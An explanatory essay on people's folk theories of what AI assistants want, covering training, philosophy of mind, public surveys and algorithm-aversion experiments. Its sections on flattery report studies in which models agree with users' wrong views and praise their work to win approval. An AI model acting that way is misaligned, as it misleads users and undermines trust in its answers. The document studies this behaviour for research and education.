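# What people think AI systems want, and how those beliefs shape what they ask for

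## What is a folk theory of an AI system, and when is it mistaken?

People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude hold informal beliefs about how these systems work and what they want. Some think an assistant tries to please them. Others expect it to follow instructions literally, or to choose much as a sensible person would, and some think it wants nothing. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study these beliefs because almost every request leaves out some details, and which details people feel safe leaving out plausibly depends on how they expect the assistant to handle what is missing.

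Suppose three people each want an AI assistant to book the cheapest flight from London to Lisbon on the same Friday. One expects the assistant to take her request literally. To avoid a 5 a.m. departure with two changes, she asks for the cheapest flight that leaves after 8 a.m., has at most one stop and includes a cabin bag in the price. Her brother expects the assistant to choose as a reasonable friend would, so he asks only for the cheapest flight between the two cities that day. He assumes it won't send him through Warsaw overnight to save four pounds. Their colleague believes the assistant is eager to please and will call whatever it finds a great deal, so she asks for the five lowest fares with all fees included and tells it to say if none is worth buying.

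Real users may be less consistent than this. A short request can also come from someone who has no theory of the assistant, or who hasn't worked out what they want in a flight.

### Folk theories and mental models

A folk theory is an informal belief, built from experience and hearsay, about how a system works or what it wants. The word "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the education of the person who gives it. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too, often alongside a correct technical account. Today's assistants run on large language models, which are systems trained on huge amounts of text.

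Researchers were studying folk theories of social media before ChatGPT existed. The works Lin cites for the definition include a 2017 study by DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz on resistance to a change in Twitter's algorithm under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. Users cannot see the algorithm that ranks their feed, so they explain it to themselves from what appears on the screen and what other people say. An assistant is just as opaque, but it takes instructions in ordinary language, so a user's theory can directly shape the wording of a request.

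A mental model is the picture of a system that a user relies on to predict it. Researchers usually distinguish functional models, which concern what a system does ("it invents references when I ask about obscure subjects"), from structural models, which concern how it works inside ("it looks the answer up in a database"). In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies that tried to elicit people's mental models of AI, and found that these two categories no longer cover the field, since many studies also deal with analogies and human-like descriptions of the system. They also found that some studies test how well people understand one particular system, while others examine what people think about a whole class of systems. The distinction matters because someone's opinion of "AI" in general may be a poor guide to what they expect of the assistant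 they are using.

People think about what an assistant wants in human terms, and they use these beliefs to guess what it will do next. They can hold the beliefs without much conviction. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users respond to manipulative chatbot behaviour, participants reasoned about the system as if it had a mind while accepting that it was statistical. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* observes that a belief can affect what people do even if it is technically inaccurate. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes an example from work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro. When ChatGPT produced nonsense, people with a computing background or long experience of such models treated it as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced similar replies of its own accord, and found them uncanny.

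### Where an assistant's defaults come from

All three travellers are guessing at the assistant's default behaviour, meaning what it does about any point the request leaves open. Their theories predict much the same booking unless the request leaves such gaps.

Developers produce these defaults in stages. They first train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model can then continue almost any kind of writing, but it has no settled way of treating a request. Next, the developers train it towards the responses they prefer. In instruction tuning, they show it requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's preferences among answers, turn those preferences into a reward signal, and adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. The traveller who thinks the assistant is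 eager to please is therefore partly right, although raters can also reward candour.

This later training changes the same weights (the numbers inside the network) that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Many people picture it instead as a filter on top of a neutral machine, which Lin counts among the misconceptions. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is censored in both ways, with some of its political censorship in the weights and some in separate filters around the official app. Outside groups have downloaded the weights and retrained the model to answer questions it used to refuse.

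When a company builds a product on a model, it adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users seldom see. It may also add tools, such as web search or a booking service, and notes from past conversations. The user's message comes after all of this. The same model can therefore behave quite differently in two products, and a belief that someone formed while using one may be wrong about the other.

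Some developers publish their intended defaults. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wrote that its models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to the three travellers. In it, OpenAI rejects a model that follows instructions "only literally" or that "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants. OpenAI therefore rejects both the literal servant and the flatterer, and describes something closer to the reasonable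 friend, but one who checks first when the traveller might regret the booking.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The models are to follow a "chain of command", a ranking of instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. A small number of rules cannot be changed by anyone but OpenAI. Most of the rest are defaults, which OpenAI calls the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Tone and style may shift on a hint from the context, but truthfulness and objectivity may shift only on an explicit instruction. So a user can get a chatty answer by writing chattily, but has to ask for a one-sided argument.

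A developer's stated intentions are weak evidence of how its models behave. OpenAI concedes in the March post that its models do not yet fully match the Spec. Training can lag behind a revision or contradict it, no training covers every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers elsewhere. In tests released with the post, OpenAI scored its later GPT-5 models in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. The tests covered text conversations but not tasks a model carries out for somebody, such as booking a flight.

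### What "the AI wants" can mean

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called a method of prediction that everybody uses the "intentional stance". People treat a system as a rational agent, attribute to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and work out what such an agent would do. In his standard example, a player guesses a chess computer's next move by asking what an opponent who wanted to win would do, without looking at the program. Dennett held that where the method works, it picks out "real patterns" in behaviour that a purely physical description would miss. All three travellers take the intentional stance, but they disagree about which desires to attribute to the system.

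Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, groups views on whether the assistant really wants anything into three families, and sets consciousness aside.

One answer is that "the AI wants X" is simply false. The usual argument for this is that a language model only computes probabilities for the next token, so talk of wants explains nothing further. Shevlin thinks this is too quick. The same system can be described at several levels, so a complete account of the neurons in a brain would not show that people lack desires. A better argument is that human writing is full of people saying what they want and feel, and a model trained on that writing will produce such sentences whether or not it wants or feels anything. Its saying "I want to help" is therefore very poor evidence that it wants to. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* goes further, arguing that language models cannot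 plausibly have the kinds of intention that literal meaning requires, although people can still learn true things from the output.

Another view is that an AI system's wants are a useful fiction. Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people treat a chatbot as they treat a character in a play, whose motives they follow without supposing that the character exists. This view accounts well for the odder things that models produce. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business in the company's offices, the model announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". Someone who thinks of this as role-play need not be puzzled by it. Shevlin objects that a character on a stage is predictable because there is an actor or author with real intentions behind it. If nobody is playing the part, the success of the predictions needs some other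 explanation. The detachment is also hard to maintain in practice, since the makers of companion apps such as Replika often design them to weaken it.

The remaining answer is that the sentence can be true, in a thin sense, of a minimal agent. Shevlin calls belief and desire "shallow" concepts because people ascribe them on the strength of stable behaviour, whatever produces it. We say that a colleague who buys a lottery ticket every week wants to win, without examining his brain. Pain and nausea are "deep" by comparison, because they are tied to particular bodily mechanisms that a language model lacks. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, notes that if humans wrote such replies we would assume they wanted to be cooperative, and asks whether the same holds for the models. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*,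 hold that anyone who denies that models have such attitudes owes an equally powerful explanation of what the models do. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also examine the models' internal states, and argue that these meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. Stricter theories make this answer harder to defend. On Jerry Fodor's account, a belief must have a particular internal structure, so a system might behave in every respect as if it wanted something without wanting anything.

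### Judging a belief by its predictions

For the purpose of understanding requests, a belief about an AI system is mistaken when it predicts the system's behaviour badly, whether or not the system has a mind. This test is convenient, but there is also a philosophical case for focusing on behaviour. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that attempts to find beliefs and desires by inspecting a model's internals are too fragile, and that interpretation has to start from what the model does.

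How well mental terms predict a model is also something one can measure, at least for belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they put 16 differently worded questions, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief, and tied each yes-or-no decision to it by a simple rule:

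logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and α and β are constants fitted to each question. When β is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers well, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Weaker models scored much lower. The experiment concerns beliefs about yes-or-no facts and does not show what any model wants, but it suggests that treating a model as a coherent believer has become more reliable as models have improved.

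A statement can be technically true and still make a bad folk theory. "It's just autocomplete" correctly describes a base model's training objective, but someone who relies on it will underestimate an assistant that can use tools. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model connected to a public genetics database, which scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Conversely, "it wants to help me" may be false on the strictest account of wanting but still serve a user well from day to day.

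Other beliefs are mistaken on any account. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) examines an exchange in which ChatGPT assured a user named Guinzburg that it could read her texts with a discerning eye. ChatGPT was not retrieving the texts, so anyone who believed the assurance would have expected comments on writing it had no access to.

Whether a belief is mistaken also depends on which system it describes, and when. Women who took part in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) often assumed that a chatbot searches databases or rephrases online sources. This is wrong for a language model on its own, which answers from its weights, but becomes correct if a developer gives the model a search tool. Training can also make a belief outdated. OpenAI says that its Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering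 a hard calculation, and that newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. A user who learned to add "show your working first" to every sum was right that older models might otherwise skip this step, but training has mostly fixed the problem in newer ones.

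## What do people say AI systems want?

Pollsters and psychologists ask people whether AI systems are conscious far more often than they ask what the systems want. The closest thing to a direct question comes from the polling firm Verasight, which asked American adults in September 2025 to what extent they believed their main AI assistant "has intentions". Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports that 37% said it probably or definitely does, 47% said it probably or definitely does not, and 16% were not sure.

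These are probably the views of a narrower group, although Verasight reports them as those of Americans in general. Only 353 of the survey's 1,519 respondents answered this question, and Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI for mental health feel little attachment* describes 353 respondents to the same survey as adults who have used an AI tool for mental health or emotional support. That number fits with Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support*, in which 22% of the full sample said they had used AI this way. People who confide in a chatbot may be more likely than others to believe it has intentions, although 56% of this group felt little or no attachment to the AI they used most. The margin of error on each figure is 6.8 percentage points, which is too large to establish that doubters outnumber believers even within this group.

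A "yes" also doesn't show which intentions the respondent had in mind. Someone who thinks their assistant means to help them would have given Verasight the same answer as someone who thinks it means to keep them paying for a subscription.

### Questions about consciousness

The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked a stratified sample of 300 people in the United States how often they used ChatGPT and whether they thought it could be conscious or have other mental states, such as making plans, reasoning and feeling emotions. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reports that two-thirds credited it with some degree of consciousness, and that people who used it more were more likely to do so. Colombatto takes this as a sign that conversation alone can persuade people that something has a mind. People who already see a mind in ChatGPT may also enjoy talking to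 it more, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, found much lower figures when they asked for a plain yes or no. They ran three nationally representative surveys of US adults with the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit, and defined sentience for respondents as the capacity for good and bad experiences. In each survey, about one in five said yes to "Do you think any robots/AIs that currently exist are sentient?" The latest, run from May to July 2023 with 1,099 respondents, also included the question "Do you think ChatGPT is sentient?", to which only 10% said yes. Respondents saw more mind in AI than four of the researchers had predicted in writing before the first survey in 2021. The tendency to see mind in AI grew between 2021 and 2023, but these surveys predate the assistants people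 use now.

We can't infer much from this about what people think AI systems want. Psychologists often divide the perception of minds into "experience", such as pain, fear and pleasure, and "agency", such as self-control and memory. Someone can think that ChatGPT feels nothing and still believe that it is trying to please them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, also focuses mainly on experience.

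People find it hard to report what they believe about the nature of an AI system, as *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) notes, so researchers often approach those beliefs indirectly. They give people a list of mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired, and ask how far the system has each one. That study used a list of forty. Such ratings make it easy to compare systems. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 1,108 US residents rated a selection from 14 AIs and 12 other entities for mind and morality, with only two questions on each quality to avoid tiring them. But a questionnaire like this has at most one item on having intentions, with no follow-up about what those intentions might be.

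### Lookup tools and literal servants

In interviews, focus groups and forum posts, people express five rough types of belief about what an AI assistant wants. Some see it as a lookup tool with no aims, and others as a servant that follows requests literally. Some think it flatters them, some think it serves the company that made it, and some think it has goals of its own. One person can hold several of these beliefs at once.

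The best-documented belief is that AI is a lookup tool. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and asked what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. Mishra (2026) analysed the full dataset in *How do people think AI works?* and found that 45% thought the AI was looking up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it was following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the answer Mishra counts as correct, that the AI guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, as 44% chose the database and 27% chose word guessing.

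So about two-thirds of respondents pictured a machine that fetches text somebody has already written, and such a machine has no obvious need to want anything. But the survey can't show that they would deny it has aims, because all four answers describe a mechanism. A respondent who thought ChatGPT was trying to please him had no way to say so. Some who chose the database answer may also have been loosely describing what they had seen on the screen, since assistants with a search tool do look things up.

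Programmers and students give similar answers. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which students most often thought of assistants like ChatGPT as information retrieval tools, and many expected them to work by keyword. The researchers also looked for misconceptions in 500 conversations about Python programming from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot could not search the web, open files or run code, but some users wrote to it as if it could. The researchers acknowledge that a user who pastes in a web address may only be checking whether it works, so the conversations can suggest a misconception but not prove it.

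Believing that a chatbot looks up its answers encourages people to expect correct ones. In *GenAI-101*, Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi (2025) gave 568 undergraduates 14 multiple-choice questions about how language models work, with wrong options such as searching the web or reasoning like a human. They also asked the students how likely a chatbot was to get each of 17 tasks right, and compared these estimates with how often real chatbots succeeded in five attempts. The students often overestimated the chatbots, but those who knew more about how the models work made more accurate estimates.

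When people describe AI in their own words, they also seem to talk more about how it works and what it is used for than about its motives. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed focus groups in which laypeople explained generative AI chatbots. The participants' theories covered how chatbots work, where their knowledge comes from, what characteristics they have, and what people expected of them. Participants formed these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects.

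Ganguly, Garika and Johri (2026), in *Uncovering Students' Mental Models of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, collected 64 concept maps from undergraduates on a technology ethics course. They sorted the maps into five categories: technical process, educational tool, awareness of consequences, a transitional model and an integrated one. The students mostly wrote down the names of tools and their applications, and much less about how the technology works or when to use it. None of the categories concerns what the AI wants, but the students were mapping the *use* of generative AI, so they had little reason to mention motives.

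There is far less evidence that people see the assistant as a literal servant. Some of it comes from *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of flattery based on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, all from the second half of 2025. A few of the users it cites had theories about wording. One had replaced "You are" with "Be" in ChatGPT's personalisation settings and found that ChatGPT became much more robotic, apparently because it treated "Be" as a command. Another compared ChatGPT to a toddler who, on hearing "don't do X", picks up only the X. Both believed that small changes of wording could decide what they got, which is only part of the literal servant theory.

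Other people expect an assistant to do more than they asked. One misconception that O'Brien and colleagues collected from earlier studies is that ChatGPT tests its code before returning it. A programmer who believes this has little reason to ask for tests.

### Goals of its own

The 37% in Verasight's poll who answered "yes" to the question about intentions don't necessarily think their assistant has its own agenda, since an assistant that intends only to answer a question still has an intention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even weaker sense from Attah, in which a system needs only a range of choices to have communicative intentions. Respondents could also answer "yes" without believing that the assistant has an inner life if they treat intentions as a useful way to predict what it will do, as Dennett's chess player does.

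Everyday talk is no better as evidence. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study in the United States and India, many people spoke of what chatbots "know", "understand" or "think". According to the researchers, the interviewees had no clear words for how a chatbot processes information, so they borrowed words for what humans do. Someone who says that ChatGPT "wants" to keep her talking may be doing the same.

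A researcher in O'Brien's group had come across a user who went further. A chatbot had told this person that a task would take several weeks, and the user came back weeks later to ask how the work was going. The user believed the chatbot had kept working while they were away. But the task was the user's own, and nothing in the story suggests the user thought the chatbot had plans of its own.

Belief in an AI's abilities, or fear of them, is more common, but neither is a belief about what today's assistants want. A person could hold both views and still see the assistant on her phone as a tool. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports a US survey from March 2025 in which 49% of language model users thought the models were smarter than themselves. In the 2023 surveys by Anthis and colleagues, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

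People's reactions to apologies are also hard to interpret. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people a chatbot making a mistake and had them choose between pairs of apologies. The participants generally preferred an apology that explained why the error happened, but when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving, they preferred one that acknowledged the hurt. The philosopher Nick Smith argues that a full apology requires sincere intentions and someone with the standing to accept blame. Participants could pick the better-worded apology without believing that anyone was sorry, so they may not have thought the chatbot met either requirement.

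### Flattery and who is behind it

Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, praise them and avoid challenging them "sycophancy". It is the only motive users discuss at length, and they disagree about what causes it.

Some of the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied explained AI flattery in ways that don't require anyone to have planned it. Some blamed training, arguing that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. Researchers give a similar explanation, but only about 0.05% of the discussion mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main cause. Others attributed the flattery to the text the model learned from, arguing that people value agreeableness above facts and write accordingly.

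Many users thought that OpenAI had deliberately made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people engaged and win subscribers. One compared this to the features that keep people on social networks. Another posted what they said was an old system prompt for GPT-4o, in which OpenAI instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". An instruction like that is good evidence that the company wanted this conversational style, but weaker evidence of why, since people also tend to like natural conversation. In the users' theory, the assistant is an agent of its company and flatters people to serve the company's interests.

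A third group held users responsible for the model's behavior. One person described the model as a mirror that returns whatever tone and opinions it receives. Another thought that everyone's conversations shape the model, so people who enjoy praise cause it to praise everyone else too.

People's beliefs about what causes flattery may affect how they respond to it. Users who see ChatGPT as a mirror can try to reveal less about themselves in their prompts. One Reddit user recommended asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, without mentioning having felt ill after eating one, so that ChatGPT couldn't predict what the person wanted to hear. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions for reducing flattery. Someone who believes the company built the flattery in might see less point in rewording prompts and move to a competitor instead, as some users did.

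People can blame a company for what its chatbot says without believing that the chatbot is on the company's side, just as they hold a manufacturer responsible for a faulty kettle. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about misleading answers from ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. The most common complaints were that answers were oversimplified (54%) or outdated (42%). Participants held developers and hosting platforms responsible, and users to a lesser extent. Zhan and colleagues use the term "banal deception" for cases where a machine misleads people without any motive, and most of these complaints fit it well.

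The flatterer theory predicts assistants' behavior fairly well. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini without assigning it a special personality. On three sets of questions where a neutral model would agree with the user's stated view half the time, it agreed between 72% and 80% of the time. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the model's feedback was more positive than its neutral feedback in 95% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. After repeated pressure from a user who supported a wrong answer, it ended up correct on 60% of questions, compared with 82% when it was instructed to put accuracy above agreement.

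### Whether users notice

In the Reddit posts, people who suspected ChatGPT of flattery found ways to test it. Some gave it business ideas they knew were bad and watched it approve them. Others pretended to be somebody else, compared its answers with those of rival models, or rephrased the same question and found that it contradicted itself. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so the posts can't be used to estimate how many people notice it. Not everyone who noticed objected. By a rough count of emotional words, 9.5% of the discussion was negative about flattery and 10% was positive. Some users said ChatGPT's affirmation had helped them through a crisis.

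*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which most participants did not notice that a chatbot was excessively sycophantic. The researchers gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two faulty programs each to fix, one with the help of an ordinary chatbot and the other with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. They did not tell the students that the chatbots differed. When students asked questions that rested on a misconception, the sycophantic chatbot tended to go along with it. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the ordinary chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one.

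People may even mistake flattery for impartiality. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants wrote down their thoughts after using a chatbot, and an AI model checked whether they had called it objective, unbiased or neutral. They did so in 7% of cases when the chatbot was sycophantic and 8% when it was not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Flattery therefore doesn't seem to have made the chatbot seem much less impartial. The share who thought it was impartial could be much higher in both groups, since these figures count only people who brought up objectivity unprompted.

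A user can therefore believe the flatterer theory and still fail to apply it to the answer they are reading. The Reddit posters often had an advantage over Bo's students because they already knew the right answer, or knew that their own idea was bad.

### Why the answers disagree

The surveys found that 10% of Americans think ChatGPT is sentient, that two-thirds think it has some degree of consciousness, and that 37% think their main assistant has intentions. These figures can all be accurate, because they come from different questions. The two-thirds who think ChatGPT has "some degree" of consciousness can include anyone who wouldn't rule it out, even people who think it very unlikely. Many of them would probably answer "no" or "not sure" if the only other choice were "yes". Anthis and colleagues also gave their respondents a definition of sentience, while people who hear the word "conscious"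 may take it to mean anything from feeling pain to being switched on.

The same answer can also come from different states of mind. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes the states that can lie behind calling a chatbot conscious, then asks whether people deserve blame for doing so. One such state is a settled belief, but a survey records a settled belief and a passing impression in the same way. In the study of manipulative chatbots, some participants reasoned about a mind while accepting that the system was statistical, and they could honestly have answered either way.

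Multiple-choice questions can also produce opinions that people didn't have before. Of the adults in the Searchlight survey, 42% had never used a chatbot, and many of them may never have thought about how one works before taking the survey. Some of the 6% who said a human writes each answer may have been guessing.

People's stated views also don't reliably predict how they will treat an assistant. In experiments from the 1990s onwards, Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers. People can do this out of habit and, as Anthis and colleagues point out, without consciously believing that the computer is like a person. Some researchers get around the problem by paying people for correctly predicting an AI's choices, which gives them a reason to base their answers on what they really expect.

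The gap between what people say they want from AI and what they rate highly is especially clear for flattery. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when describing what they expected of AI. Naveed and Fain then had 200 people in the United States discuss three political questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version instructed to value accuracy over agreement scored 3.7 out of 5 for respect, while the most sycophantic version scored 4.5. People were also less satisfied with the accuracy-focused version than with any other, and trusted it less than the ordinary model. However, making the model more sycophantic than usual did not significantly raise its ratings.

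The low ratings don't show that people prefer falsehoods. The discussions were about matters of opinion, so participants had no wrong answers to catch, and the researchers measured accuracy in separate tests. Their instructions also changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so the ratings may reflect its tone. A person who says she wants the truth from an assistant and then marks it down for a blunt reply may still want the truth, but told more kindly.

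## When do people turn to an algorithm, and when do they avoid it?

To see what people do and not just what they say, psychologists often pay them for accurate forecasts and let them rely on an algorithm, another person or themselves. Most of these experiments used simple statistical models and predate ChatGPT, so they are only indirect evidence of how people treat an assistant. But they do show what makes people willing to rely on a machine's judgement, and some of the beliefs involved.

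The two best-known sets of experiments seem at first to give opposite answers.

### Betting against the better forecaster

In the first study of *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 participants played university admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done, using details such as test scores, work experience and essay quality. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. Before the paid round, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results. Others saw the model's forecasts and the results, saw both sets of forecasts, or skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to stake their bonus for ten new forecasts on the model or on their own judgement.

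People who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it was the better bet in every condition. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same when participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which the human forecasters made almost twice as much error as the model, and again when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts. Of the participants who saw both forecasters perform, 83% saw the model outperform the human. In three of the four studies that varied what people saw, even those who saw the model do better were significantly less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform.

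People seem to lose more confidence after seeing a machine's mistakes than after seeing a human's. In the first study, people who had not seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at just over 3 on a five-point scale, on average, compared with about 2.5 among those who had. Seeing their own larger mistakes barely changed people's confidence in themselves. Unrealistic expectations may contribute. In one of the airline studies, participants with no experience of the task expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it could manage only 6. But they were just as unrealistic about themselves, expecting to get 17 right when human forecasters managed about 2.

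Researchers call this pattern algorithm aversion. Strictly, the term applies only when people prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even though the algorithm is at least as good, since avoiding a bad algorithm is sensible.

### The same advice with a different label

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) kept the advice identical and changed only the description of its source. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Some read that this was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm only averaged the estimates, and the advice was off by only a pound.

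The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move toward it, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it. Someone who guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and then says 153 has moved halfway, which gives a weight of 0.5. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The gap was similar when they forecast songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how much a stranger would like a possible date (0.38 against 0.26).

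Logg and colleagues named this algorithm appreciation. They described the dating experiment to 119 academic researchers in their field and paid them for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would prefer the human advice.

"Appreciation" may overstate how much participants trusted the algorithm. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some people that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm using the estimates of 314 people. Participants trusted the algorithm more than the person, but they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward the algorithm's. They should have adopted its estimate entirely, because an average of 314 guesses is so much better than one guess.

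### How both results can be right

The two sets of experiments differ most in whether participants had seen how the algorithm performed. Logg's participants never learned how accurate it was. In the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, aversion appeared after people had seen the model make mistakes, and participants who had not seen it perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster. Logg and colleagues point out that later writers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general, which the paper does not claim.

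People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgment or someone else's. Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without feedback and varied whether the human forecast came from the participant or from another person. 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's forecast, and 66% chose it over their own. So some of what looks like distrust of machines is confidence in one's own opinion. That confidence can't explain everything, because people who had seen the model err also turned away from it in favour of a stranger's forecast.

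Experience in a field can make people less willing to take advice. Logg and colleagues asked 70 US national security professionals and a general online sample to forecast world events, such as when Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the amateurs', because the amateurs had used the advice.

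People don't always turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which participants kept agreeing with a computerised "expert system" after seeing it err. In the forecasting experiments, the true answer appeared beside each forecast, but a chatbot's errors are often much harder to spot, as they were for the students whose sycophantic chatbot agreed with their misconceptions. Users may therefore keep trusting an assistant because they haven't noticed its mistakes.

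### A little control

People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict how high school students had scored on a maths test, as a percentile from 1 to 100. Participants could use a statistical model, which they were told was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

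The amount of control people had over the forecasts hardly mattered, as long as they had some. In a later study with 816 participants, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move each one by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. Participants moved the forecasts by less than they were allowed, on average by 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when it was 2. Those who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate than those who couldn't, mainly because more of them used the model.

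Adjusting a model's forecast by 2 percentiles does very little when the model misses by 17.5, so an expectation of correcting its errors can't be why participants chose it. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people dislike an algorithm's rigidity. People accept that it does better on average but expect it to go wrong in particular cases, and they want to be able to step in when it does. They may also simply like having a say. Under either explanation, a chat assistant has an advantage over the statistical models in these experiments, because anyone who dislikes its answer can ask for another.

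### What the averages show

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) is a meta-analysis that pools 440 results from studies conducted over two decades, with 76,142 participants in total. It found a slight preference for humans over AI, with an average Cohen's d of −0.21. Cohen's d here is the average response to AI minus the average response to humans, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual responses vary.

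A figure like −0.21 is easier to understand as a contest. Pick one person's rating of an AI at random and another person's rating of a human doing the same job. If both sets of ratings follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the probability that the AI gets the higher rating is

P(AI rated higher) = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(−0.148) ≈ 0.44

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number. The √2 comes in because the difference between two independent ratings varies more than either rating does. So the AI wins about 44% of the time, against 50% if people had no preference. This doesn't mean that 44% of people prefer AI. The same figure could arise if everybody rated the AI slightly lower than the human.

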